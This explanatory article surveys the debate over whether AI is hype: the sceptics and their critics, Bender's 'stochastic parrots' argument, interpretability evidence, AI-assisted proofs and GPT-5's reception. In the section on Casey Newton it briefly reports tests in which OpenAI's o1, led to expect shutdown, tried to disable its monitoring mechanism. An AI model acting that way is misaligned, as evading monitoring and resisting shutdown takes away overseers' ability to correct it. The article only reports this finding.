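# The claim that AI is all hype and not improving, and the argument that it discourages regulation

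## What the sceptics claim and what their critics say follows

"AI is all hype" is shorthand for a sceptical view of artificial intelligence that spread after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Academics, journalists, investors and politicians have all voiced it. Their doubts mostly concern generative AI, systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. Some doubt that these systems work as advertised. Others accept that they work but doubt that progress will last or that the products will ever earn back their cost. Sceptics and their critics also accuse each other of weakening the case for regulating AI.

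### The technology in dispute

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. "Large" refers to the amount of training text and to the billions or more of adjustable numbers inside the model.

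Engineers first set those numbers by training the model to predict the next token. They feed it existing text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust the numbers to make that token more probable. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. After "The capital of France is", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.2 gets about 1.6. Nobody enters facts about France by hand. Many researchers think that a model can keep the penalty low over trillions of predictions only by building some internal picture of what the text is about. Others, notably the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, deny that this amounts to understanding.

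A model with only this training continues text, and does not reliably answer questions. Companies therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, a person or an automatic check scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes the aim as changing from the word that would come next on the internet to the response that a person would prefer. Reasoning models get further training in working through problems step by step, and they write out a "chain of thought" before the final answer. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and the best-known sceptic in this dispute, regards them in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* as an attempt to rescue language models from their built-in limits. Models still write one token at a time, so "it just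 predicts the next word" remains true of how they write, but it no longer fully describes what the training rewards.

Evidence of AI progress comes largely from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare models. *Beyond the AI hype*, an explainer for policymakers from CFG, uses an example from the book *AI Snake Oil* to show that a high score can mislead. GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, scored in the 90th percentile on a bar exam, but its training text may have included the questions, and practising law is different from taking exams. Benchmarks also become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach the maximum. On TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, the best score rose from 58% in 2022 to 91.1% in January 2025, close to the 94% that people score, which left little room to measure further improvement.

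Still, some benchmark results have changed sceptics' minds. François Chollet, a researcher who doubted that language models could reason, designed a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI to be hard for them. By early 2025 an OpenAI model had scored 75.7% on it, compared with 64.2% for people, and Chollet acknowledged that he had to revise his view of what AI can do.

The "AGI" in that name stands for artificial general intelligence, which has no agreed definition. People use the term loosely for AI that matches humans across most mental work, and "superintelligence" for AI that goes well beyond them. Much sceptical writing is about whether language models will ever lead to either, which is a separate question from whether they are useful now.

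### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls AI hype may mean that AI systems cannot do what people say they can (the capability claim), that they have stopped getting better (the stagnation claim), that they bring little economic value (the value claim), or that warnings about their dangers are advertising (the marketing claim). Any one of these claims can be true while the other three are false.

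On the capability claim, Karpf recalls in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, insisted in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. That did not happen, but AI for reading scans kept improving. In one large randomised trial that CFG cites, cancer detection rose by 29% without an increase in false alarms.

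A technology can stagnate and still be useful. A route planner that is no better than it was five years ago still gets drivers home and saves them time, and its makers may be sincere when they warn people to watch the road.

The value claim can be true of a technology that works and is improving. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (November 2026), Marcus allowed that the models may be getting better, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. Molly White, a writer known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, found the tools handy for some jobs in *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, but doubted that this justified the harm. A profitable AI industry would answer Marcus's objection, which is about returns on investment, but not White's, which is about harm to everyone else.

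One example for the marketing claim is from 2026, when Anthropic limited a model called Mythos to selected organisations because it was good at finding security holes in software. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought the announcement was probably somewhere between marketing hype and proper caution. People in the industry had told him that the tool was good and useful, though not magical, so the warning could be true even if the company profited from it.

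Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Tests are relevant to the claim about capability, test scores over time to the claim about stagnation, and company accounts and workplace studies to the claim about value. Assessing the marketing claim requires some knowledge of motives, and even proof of a motive would not show whether the danger exists.

In practice people run the claims together. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*, accuses Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the industry's finances, of doing this. Piper says Zitron doubts that AI is a thing at all, that it has uses, that the uses have economic value, that the revenue figures are real and that the companies will build the data centres they have planned. Piper objects that making so many denials at once leaves a person unable to sort them by plausibility. Sceptics complain that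 their critics do the same. Kevin Roose, then a technology reporter at the New York Times, wrote that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while in denial about how useful it is. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* replied that this is trivially true as worded, but that Roose wanted it to carry "an entire suite of claims" besides.

### "Fake and sucks" against "real and dangerous"

Casey Newton, who runs the technology newsletter Platformer, gave the dispute its best-known labels there on 5 December 2024, in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He had just attended the Curve, a conference in Berkeley, California, for AI engineers, safety researchers and people from government. He was struck by how much critics who write about AI from outside differed from critics who build or study it. The outsiders, as he heard them, held that AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders held that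 it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the insiders.

Newton counted generative AI as "real" if it was a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in the following year, and a list of uses, including a bank that had halved its customers' losses to scams. This is evidence against the sceptics' claim about AI's value. It is weaker evidence about capability, since people sometimes spend heavily on things that fail, and Newton himself mentions the crypto crash. To support the claim that AI is "dangerous", he cited OpenAI's own tests of o1, its new reasoning model. When testers led o1 to expect a shutdown, it tried to disable the mechanism monitoring it in 5% of cases.

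Newton then presented the opposing view as a single argument. In that view, language models only predict and do not grasp concepts as people do, so they cannot become superintelligent. Making them bigger has begun to bring diminishing returns. The limits are permanent, so Silicon Valley will probably never recoup its investment. Combining the capability, stagnation and value claims makes the sceptic easy to beat, because refuting one claim seems to refute them all.

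His main complaint was that sceptics focus on what AI does worst while engineers improve what it does best. Marcus had published prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them all right. Marcus answered that newer models had trained on those examples and would still miss slight variations. That was a reasonable concern in 2024, but it does not explain later results in mathematics, because a previously unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. *Introducing Machine Gods* (Newton and Roose, 2026) notes that software now solves decades-old problems in an afternoon.

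Newton rejects the capability, stagnation and value claims, though in 2026 he and Roose conceded that the first waves of AI had not delivered the miracles that company heads promised. He partly accepts the marketing claim, writing in *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) that critics can reasonably accuse AI companies of marketing and of trying to shape regulation in their own interest, but that people should still take the warnings seriously. He disclosed there that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

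### The replies

Marcus replied almost at once in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. His main objection was that Newton had set up a false choice between AI being stupid and AI being dangerous, when it can be both. A system whose output isn't tied to the facts is well suited to propaganda, and an army might let a system that makes things up choose targets. Marcus also complained that Newton conflated AI in general with generative AI, when the question was whether generative AI deserved the investment. He said Newton had also wrongly attributed to him the view that superintelligence may never come. Marcus expects AGI, but not soon and not from scaling up language models alone.

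Of the four claims, Marcus holds the capability claim in a limited form. He considers language models "wildly overrated" and unreliable, but already powerful. His position on stagnation is narrower than Newton implied. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he wrote that diminishing returns means smaller gains than in 2020–2022, and that no sceptic had said gains had stopped. Part of his evidence was that Google's Gemini 2 scored 35.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 34.3 for Gemini 1.5. One pair of models on one test is weak evidence of a trend, and he relied more on remarks by industry figures such as Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

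He holds the value claim most firmly. By November 2026 he was citing a 29% fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares over six months as a sign that a bubble was bursting, though he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. But share prices reflect what investors hope to earn, so a fall is poor evidence that the tools are useless to the people who use them.

Marcus mostly rejects the marketing claim. In September 2026, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he granted that some of the companies' warnings "may just be marketing", but called for a pause because the systems are too unreliable to trust with power. That month he also argued that self-regulation is not enough, according to the headline of PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). He had already written in 2024, in his first reply to Newton, that even a 5%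 chance of his being wrong about diminishing returns was reason to prepare at once, for example by working towards a global treaty.

Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, argued instead that AI is real and the hype is manufactured. He distinguishes two ways a technology can go wrong. It may work as intended but have unexpected effects at scale, which is roughly Newton's "real and dangerous". Or institutions may build it into their work while its flaws remain. His example is ShotSpotter, which sold police departments microphones for locating gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times reported on the privacy questions, and the early debate assumed that the system worked. In 2024 the paper reported on an audit which found that it wasted officers' time.

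So Karpf accepts the capability claim in the sense that products fall short of their advertising, though he concedes that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter. He rejects the flat claim that AI is not improving, granting that GPT-4 is much more capable than GPT-3. He also suspects marketing, but more in promises than in warnings. He reads the claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI will "solve all of physics" as a pitch to investors. He also recalls Elon Musk urging people not to invest in high-speed rail on the grounds that a Musk company had something better, which Karpf sees as an attempt to block a public project. Newton responded to his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* and, by Karpf's account, stood by his framing.

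Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, thought Newton had misjudged who the sceptics are. Riley's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts them into eight groups and puts Marcus in a ninth of his own because he fits several.

| Riley's group | Some of its members | What they mainly argue |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scientists | Melanie Mitchell, François Chollet | More data and computing power alone will not produce AGI |
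| Neuroscientists and linguists | Ev Fedorenko, Tom McCoy | Fluent language is not the same as understanding |
| Art and literature | Ted Chiang, Jane Rosenzweig | Imitation threatens something essential in human expression |
| Education | Audrey Watters, Dan Meyer | Classroom technology overpromises, and AI lets students skip the thinking |
| "The DAIR wing", after a research institute | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Abeba Birhane | AI serves the powerful, as earlier technologies did |
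| "The neo-Luddite wing" | Ed Zitron, Brian Merchant | The business model and the effect on workers are both bad |
| "The Princeton school" | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor | AI is useful and sometimes harmful, but will not kill everyone |
| Technical sceptics | Simon Willison, Colin Fraser | People should understand how the tools work and where they fail |
| Gary Marcus | | Scientific, economic and social criticisms together |

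Riley thinks only the neo-Luddites come close to "fake and sucks". When he pressed Newton for names other than Marcus, Newton offered Zitron and *Pivot to AI*, a project from the same group. Riley himself holds none of the four claims outright. He writes that AI is not fake, and that sometimes it sucks and sometimes it does not. At least one person on Riley's list, the programmer Willison (2024), thought the label "technical sceptic" sounded right for him.

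Riley warns that the list is partial and that he belongs to the movement he describes, and he may be too kind to it in places. He insists that the DAIR group does not believe AI is fake, yet Bender and Hanna later called AI "a con" in a 2025 book, a charge that covers both its capability and its marketing.

Newton and Marcus agreed that AI needs a dedicated regulator. The two camps disagree about which mistake stands in the way of rules. The inaction argument is that people who believe AI is fake see nothing to prepare for, so dismissing its capabilities breeds complacency and too little regulation. Newton implies this with the phrase "phony comfort", and Transformer's writer says it most bluntly. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, the technology critic Paris Marx made the reverse argument against Newton, that exaggerating AI's capabilities, above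 all by accepting the "myth of superintelligence", leads governments to regulate in ways that suit the industry.

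## The argument that language models only imitate: "Stochastic Parrots" and The AI Con

People who say chatbots merely imitate are usually repeating, often at second hand, an argument that Emily Bender has made since 2020 with several co-authors. It is the most careful version of the capability claim, because it explains why the systems ought to fail. The argument is that a language model learns only from the form of language, and form alone cannot teach meaning, so a language model cannot really reason and nobody should rely on it. Bender defends the steps about form and meaning at length in her academic papers, but the conclusion about reasoning and reliability, which matters most in public debate, has the least support.

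### Form and meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) for other computational linguists when the leading models were Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. Colleagues had begun to write that these models "understood" text. Bender and Koller thought this claim overlooked what the training data contained.

They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. They write this relation as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what the speaker uses e to convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with a wish about an actual window. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Listeners do this partly through a second relation,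 C, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning in a language such as English, and partly by guessing at the speaker's state of mind.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 paper "Climbing towards NLU" defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. They argue that no amount of this training data is enough to learn what speakers mean or what expressions conventionally mean, because the data contains expressions without the intents behind them. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's comparison to a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. The person cannot succeed, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

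### The octopus

Their best-known argument is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting statistical patterns and in time predicts B's replies very well. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

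O handles small talk well, since a reply only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks for comments. O does not know what a coconut or a rope is, but B often answered similarly worded messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A is satisfied only because A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot help, and the bear eats A.

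The catapult example explains that people are easily fooled because the listener supplies the meaning. The bear example is a prediction that sooner or later someone will need an answer that patterns in old messages cannot provide, and the imitation will break down. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of A's plea and printed the first five completions, one of which advised strapping the sticks to your chest and running away.

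They added two narrower cases. In the first, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, is asked to run a program. In the second, a model trained on English text and, separately, on many unlabelled photographs is asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that both tests are absurdly unfair but say that this is the point, because the unfairness comes from what the training data leaves out.

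Bender and Koller allowed two exceptions to their argument, which turned out to be large. Colleagues objected that GitHub's code includes unit tests, short programs that state what output a piece of code should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller granted that a learner able to recognise those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. They also wrote that their argument does not apply to systems trained on more than form, for instance on reading-comprehension questions with marked answers.

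Experiments also gave evidence that models of the time scored well on tests by relying on superficial cues. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Niven and Kao then added copies of the questions with one piece negated, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer, and BERT's score fell to chance. Another team found that BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another largely by whether the two shared words. It did worse than chance on sentences designed so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer.

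### The parrot

The argument's slogan, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). Two of the paper's four authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's ethical AI team, and both lost their jobs there in the dispute that the paper set off. Most of the paper is about whether ever larger models are worth the money and energy they use, whether anyone can know what is in such large training sets, and who gets hurt. Less of it is about whether the models understand language.

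"Stochastic Parrots" uses the parrot metaphor in explaining why people take a model's output for meaningful text. Readers automatically picture a writer behind the words, even when there isn't one. The paper argues that a language model has no communicative intent and no model of the world or of its reader. It calls the model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because the model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to the probabilities with which they combine. The paper concludes that such models succeed only at tasks that can be done by manipulating linguistic form.

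"Stochastic Parrots" therefore raises a practical worry about responsibility. A person who writes something is responsible for whether it is true, but a model's text can enter a conversation with nobody responsible for it. One of the paper's examples is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". This is a good reason to check translations, but it does not show that a better translator is impossible.

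### The AI Con

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna extend the academic argument to the whole industry. They call "AI" a marketing term for several kinds of automation: software that makes decisions (about bail or loans, say), classifies, recommends, transcribes or translates, and generates text and images. They think lumping these together makes each look cleverer than it is. Chatbots contribute most to the effect, because people find it hard not to imagine a mind behind fluent language. In *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, they call this a "parlor trick" and write that chatbots cannot do the range of things they are supposed to do.

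*The AI Con* accepts some uses, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look, because these tools have a narrow job, suitable training data and proper testing. It describes the promises about medicine, law, teaching and scientific discovery as mostly hype, and gives examples of people who believed them. The lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. A Texas professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, believed the answer and gave the whole class incomplete grades. Galactica, a model that Meta advertised for scientific work, stayed online for three days while scientists shared the fake citations it produced.

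Bender and Hanna find a pattern in these cases, in which someone oversells a system, people use it as advertised, and they or others suffer. This is a fair warning to buyers but weak evidence about what language models can do. Two of their examples, the formula that set British school grades in 2020 and Tesla's driving software, are not language models, so Bender and Hanna do some of the lumping together of different technologies that they complain about. Their examples that do involve language models date from 2022 and 2023.

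Bender and Hanna also dismiss the idea that machines might wipe out humanity as a fantasy that flatters AI companies and distracts from harm happening now.

### From "no meaning" to "no ability"

Even if Bender and Koller are right that a system trained on form never learns meaning in their sense, it is not obvious what such a system would be unable to do. Transformer's writer highlights the words "in principle" in their central claim, which mean that no improvement in the models could count against it. The claim therefore makes no prediction about how well the models will perform.

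Bender and Koller came close to this problem when they discussed software that learns to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired translations. They wrote that if it ever became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they also suggested that accurate translation might not need understanding. Whenever a model succeeds at any other task, a defender of their argument can likewise decide that the task never needed meaning. After enough of these replies, a patient or a legislator can learn very little about what a system will do from the claim that it doesn't understand.

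Elsewhere they did claim that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They reasoned that people constantly find new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a learner can also handle endless new cases by learning a rule, as people do with addition.

The prediction failed on arithmetic. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and got seven, six, ten, five and one reply with no number in it. They thought the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on string prediction. OpenAI's GPT-3, tested the same year, fitted that description. Tom Brown and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that, after a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in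 their test right and about 80% of the three-digit additions. When they searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems, they found only 17.

### A model that saw only moves

Bender and colleagues also wrote that a language model's text has no model of the world behind it. The New York Review of Books repeated the point in a review quoted on DAIR's page for *The AI Con*, saying that the models cannot make "mental models of the world". This is a claim about what happens inside a language model, which researchers can investigate by reading and altering the numbers inside it while it runs.

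Kenneth Li and colleagues did so with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2023). Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so legality depends on the state of the board. The team trained a small GPT-type model on 20 million games, each written as a bare list of squares. The model had to predict the next square without being given the rules or shown a board, which put it in much the same position as the octopus.

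After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts. To check whether it had memorised games, the team chose one of the four possible opening moves, trained another copy without any games that began with it, and tested that copy on those games. The error rate barely changed.

Then they trained a separate small network, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% when they did the same with an untrained model. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also altered the internal activity until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position.

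Training on lists of moves alone had therefore produced a working representation of the board. This is strong evidence against the general claim that next-token prediction can yield only surface statistics. It is less clear how far the result applies to English. Othello is tiny, its rules are exact and the moves determine the board completely, whereas text describes the world incompletely and often wrongly. Ordinary text models provide some evidence. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Meta's Llama 2, though this does not prove that the model relies on that information.

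Bender and Koller could reply that nothing connects the Othello model's internal board to physical discs. That is correct by their definition of meaning, but it gives no reason to expect the model to make illegal moves.

### Training on more than text

Their argument also assumes a model trained only on text, and current products are trained in other ways too. Chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, which sometimes scores a model by running the program it wrote or comparing its solution to a maths problem with the correct one. This gives the model information about inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller said was missing from the Java example. Many models also learn from pictures paired with text, which the jumping-dogs test left out. Even the first ChatGPT had learned from people's ratings of its answers. Bender and Koller themselves listed conversations labelled by whether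 they succeeded among the data from which a learner might pick up some meaning.

On its own terms, the 2020 argument does not cover the systems that people now argue about, but later writers have mostly applied it to them anyway. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review, quotes Bender and Hanna calling ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete" and objects that they consider only the text-prediction stage of training. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, also leaves out the later training, explaining ChatGPT as a program that finds a very likely next word, with outputs "statistically recombined from the input texts".

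### Proofs that nobody had written

A system that only recombines its sources should struggle with a problem whose answer is in none of them. Bender made a similar point to Time magazine in 2023, saying that to expect a machine-learning system to learn something that isn't in its training data is "expecting magic". The website for The AI Con reprints the remark. Mathematics is a good test of this because people can agree that a problem was unsolved and that a solution is right. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle two very well-known mathematical questions.

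One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better methods had reduced this to 2 to the power cn for smaller and smaller constants c, and the hypothesis held that c could not get arbitrarily close to zero. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation by its AI, with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

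The other was the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859 and had been the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It states that all the zeros of a particular function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing a proof he had found with Claude. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge published no paper, only source code for a program called Lean. A day later the Lean community announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

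Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from stated definitions, axioms and results already proved. An accepted proof therefore can't contain a hidden gap or a step that only sounds right. People need to check only that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Yates (2026) also describes this task in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*.

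Proofs checked in Lean are hard to explain with the parrot theory, which attributes impressive output to generous readers who fill in the sense, as A did with "Cool idea, great job!". Lean checks a proof without supplying any missing meaning. The new proofs do recombine known definitions and theorems, but so does every proof that a person has ever written, so recombining in that sense is not much of a limit.

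A defender could answer that Lean code is entirely form, and that Bender and colleagues always allowed that models could succeed at manipulating form. But if the Riemann hypothesis falls within that allowance, then so does much of what people mean by reasoning, and "it only manipulates form" is no longer a reason to expect little. A better objection is that the machine had help. Alpöge is an expert, and the announcement does not separate his ideas from Claude's. The 3-SAT algorithm is less open to this objection, since no person supplied its core. Lean also helped by letting the system discard its bad attempts, and most people who use a chatbot have no such checker.

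### What the proofs leave alone

No tool like Lean can check answers to questions about a rash or a tenancy agreement. A model that can produce a correct proof may still invent a court case and present it in the same tone, so what happened to Schwartz can still happen to anyone who doesn't check. The claim that people cannot rely on these systems therefore still holds in a narrower form, as a claim about how often a given model is wrong at a given task. Tests can measure that error rate, and it can change with the next model.

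The question of whether language models understand is roughly where it was in 2020. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and in late November Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that it still lacked a complete explanation for human readers. Evidently people, as well as machines, can be right without understanding why. Bender and Koller may be right that nothing in a language model amounts to understanding in their sense, and mathematicians can accept the theorem without settling that question.

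Most of the criticisms in the 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" do not depend on the claim that language models only imitate. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from the forum site Reddit, where a 2016 survey had found that 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. The makers of another large collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, which would also have removed pages from sites made by and for gay and trans people. A model that predicts such text more accurately does not avoid the text's slant by doing so. Bender and colleagues also cite research showing that larger models are easier to prompt into revealing personal details from their training data.

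Bender and Hanna expect AI to make jobs worse without doing them well. Their main example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, when writers feared that studios would have chatbots draft scripts and then pay people the lower rate for rewriting them. *"The AI Con" Con* objects that AI cannot be useless and also replace writers. On Bender and Hanna's account, the output only has to be good enough for an employer to cut pay. But the threat to writers grows if the output is good. Bender and Hanna want harms like these regulated, and the case for regulation gets stronger if they are wrong about what the technology can do.

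## The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025: had progress stopped?

The claim that AI progress has stalled is easier to check than the argument that language models only imitate, which doesn't predict when they should fail. If progress has stalled, test scores should level off. The claim reached its widest audience after OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Within weeks, the Financial Times had asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", New Scientist had said that progress was slowing down, and two White House advisers had dismissed the idea that machines might soon match human experts.

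### What people expected and what OpenAI released

People expected a great deal from GPT-5 because of how OpenAI had made its earlier models. In January 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's penalty for wrong predictions falls along a smooth curve as engineers add text, computing power and adjustable numbers. The curve is a power law, so each further 10% cut in the penalty requires multiplying computing power by the same factor.

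Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5, as saying that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about a hundred times more computing power than the model before, counting only pretraining, the initial training to predict the next token. Both models were obvious leaps, and the name "GPT-5" led people to expect another. Altman raised hopes further by saying that the new model scared him and that it was like having a PhD adviser on any topic.

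OpenAI released something more modest, a set of several models with a router that sends each request to whichever model seems suitable. GPT-5 did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released that spring, on a number of coding benchmarks. It did much worse than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to Chollet's puzzles.

The launch went badly. The router broke, OpenAI limited how much people could use the model, and it withdrew its older models without warning. Many users missed GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI brought it back. Altman admitted the company had "totally screwed up some things". These problems were not evidence about whether AI was still improving, but they worsened the reception of a model that already fell short of people's hopes.

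### The case for a plateau

In *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, published in The New Yorker that month, the computer scientist Cal Newport made the fullest case that scaling had stopped working. His best evidence predated GPT-5. The Information had reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. xAI then trained Grok 3 on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with many times the computing power that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, and Grok 3 did not pull far ahead of its rivals.

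Newport thought that companies had responded by shifting their work to improving finished models, using reinforcement learning and letting them compute for longer before answering. He compared pretraining to building a car and this later work to tuning it, and wrote that "no amount of tweaking will turn it into a Ferrari". The gains seemed narrow to him, mostly in programming. He also doubted the benchmarks for step-by-step reasoning because Apple researchers had found that reasoning models' accuracy fell to zero once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), he said that after GPT-4 progress "fell off that curve and got a lot flatter".

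Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the 2025 models were much more useful to them than the 2024 ones. He then wrote in the New York Times that GPT-5 showed "decisively" that scaling had lost steam.

Others made stronger claims on less evidence. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Wilkins wrote in Futurism that "the tech really isn't getting better", shortly after granting that GPT-5 scored higher on benchmarks. He cited Bill Gates, who had said in 2023 that the technology had "reached a plateau". The models had improved a great deal since then, which should have made Wilkins more cautious.

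In an essay that Slashdot's *Culture Magazine Urges Professional Writers to Resist AI* quotes, the editors of the literary magazine n+1 predicted that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall". They urged writers and teachers to resist AI, which they called "the weak, narrow, crude machine" in a passage that the blog post *Note (2025-09-25 22:23)* (2025) reproduces.

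Newport said that gains had become smaller and narrower, n+1 said they would end, and Wilkins said they already had. Newport's claim is by far the easiest of the three to defend.

### A smaller step than the name implied

GPT-5 could not test the scaling law, because OpenAI had not scaled it up. Pandey said that GPT-5, unlike its predecessors, was not a hundredfold increase in scale. In his post *GPT-5*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Altman's explanation that OpenAI was short of chips. Altman said OpenAI could have built another giant model, but it would have had to disappoint many of the people who wanted to use it, so it aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run.

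Someone who thinks progress has plateaued could answer that this supports Newport, because OpenAI would have made its models bigger if that were still worthwhile, and Orion was a real attempt that disappointed. This answer has some merit as a point about pretraining, but it doesn't show that the models had stopped improving. People who use or fear a model have no reason to care which stage of training made it better.

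OpenAI had also released many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so each one looked like a small change from the last. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* therefore compared GPT-5 with models from GPT-4's generation. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built on real software bugs, while GPT-5 solved 65%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% in 2024, and GPT-5 Pro, the most expensive version, scored nearly 97%.

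The New Scientist article said that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller on many benchmarks than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the article's writer named two old ones. On the coding test HumanEval, GPT-3 solved none of the problems, GPT-4 solved 67% and GPT-5 solved 93.4%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but GPT-4 had failed only 33% of the problems, and GPT-5 cut that to 6.6%.

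### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmarks where scores get this close to the maximum are poor at comparing models released years apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a measure without a fixed maximum, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

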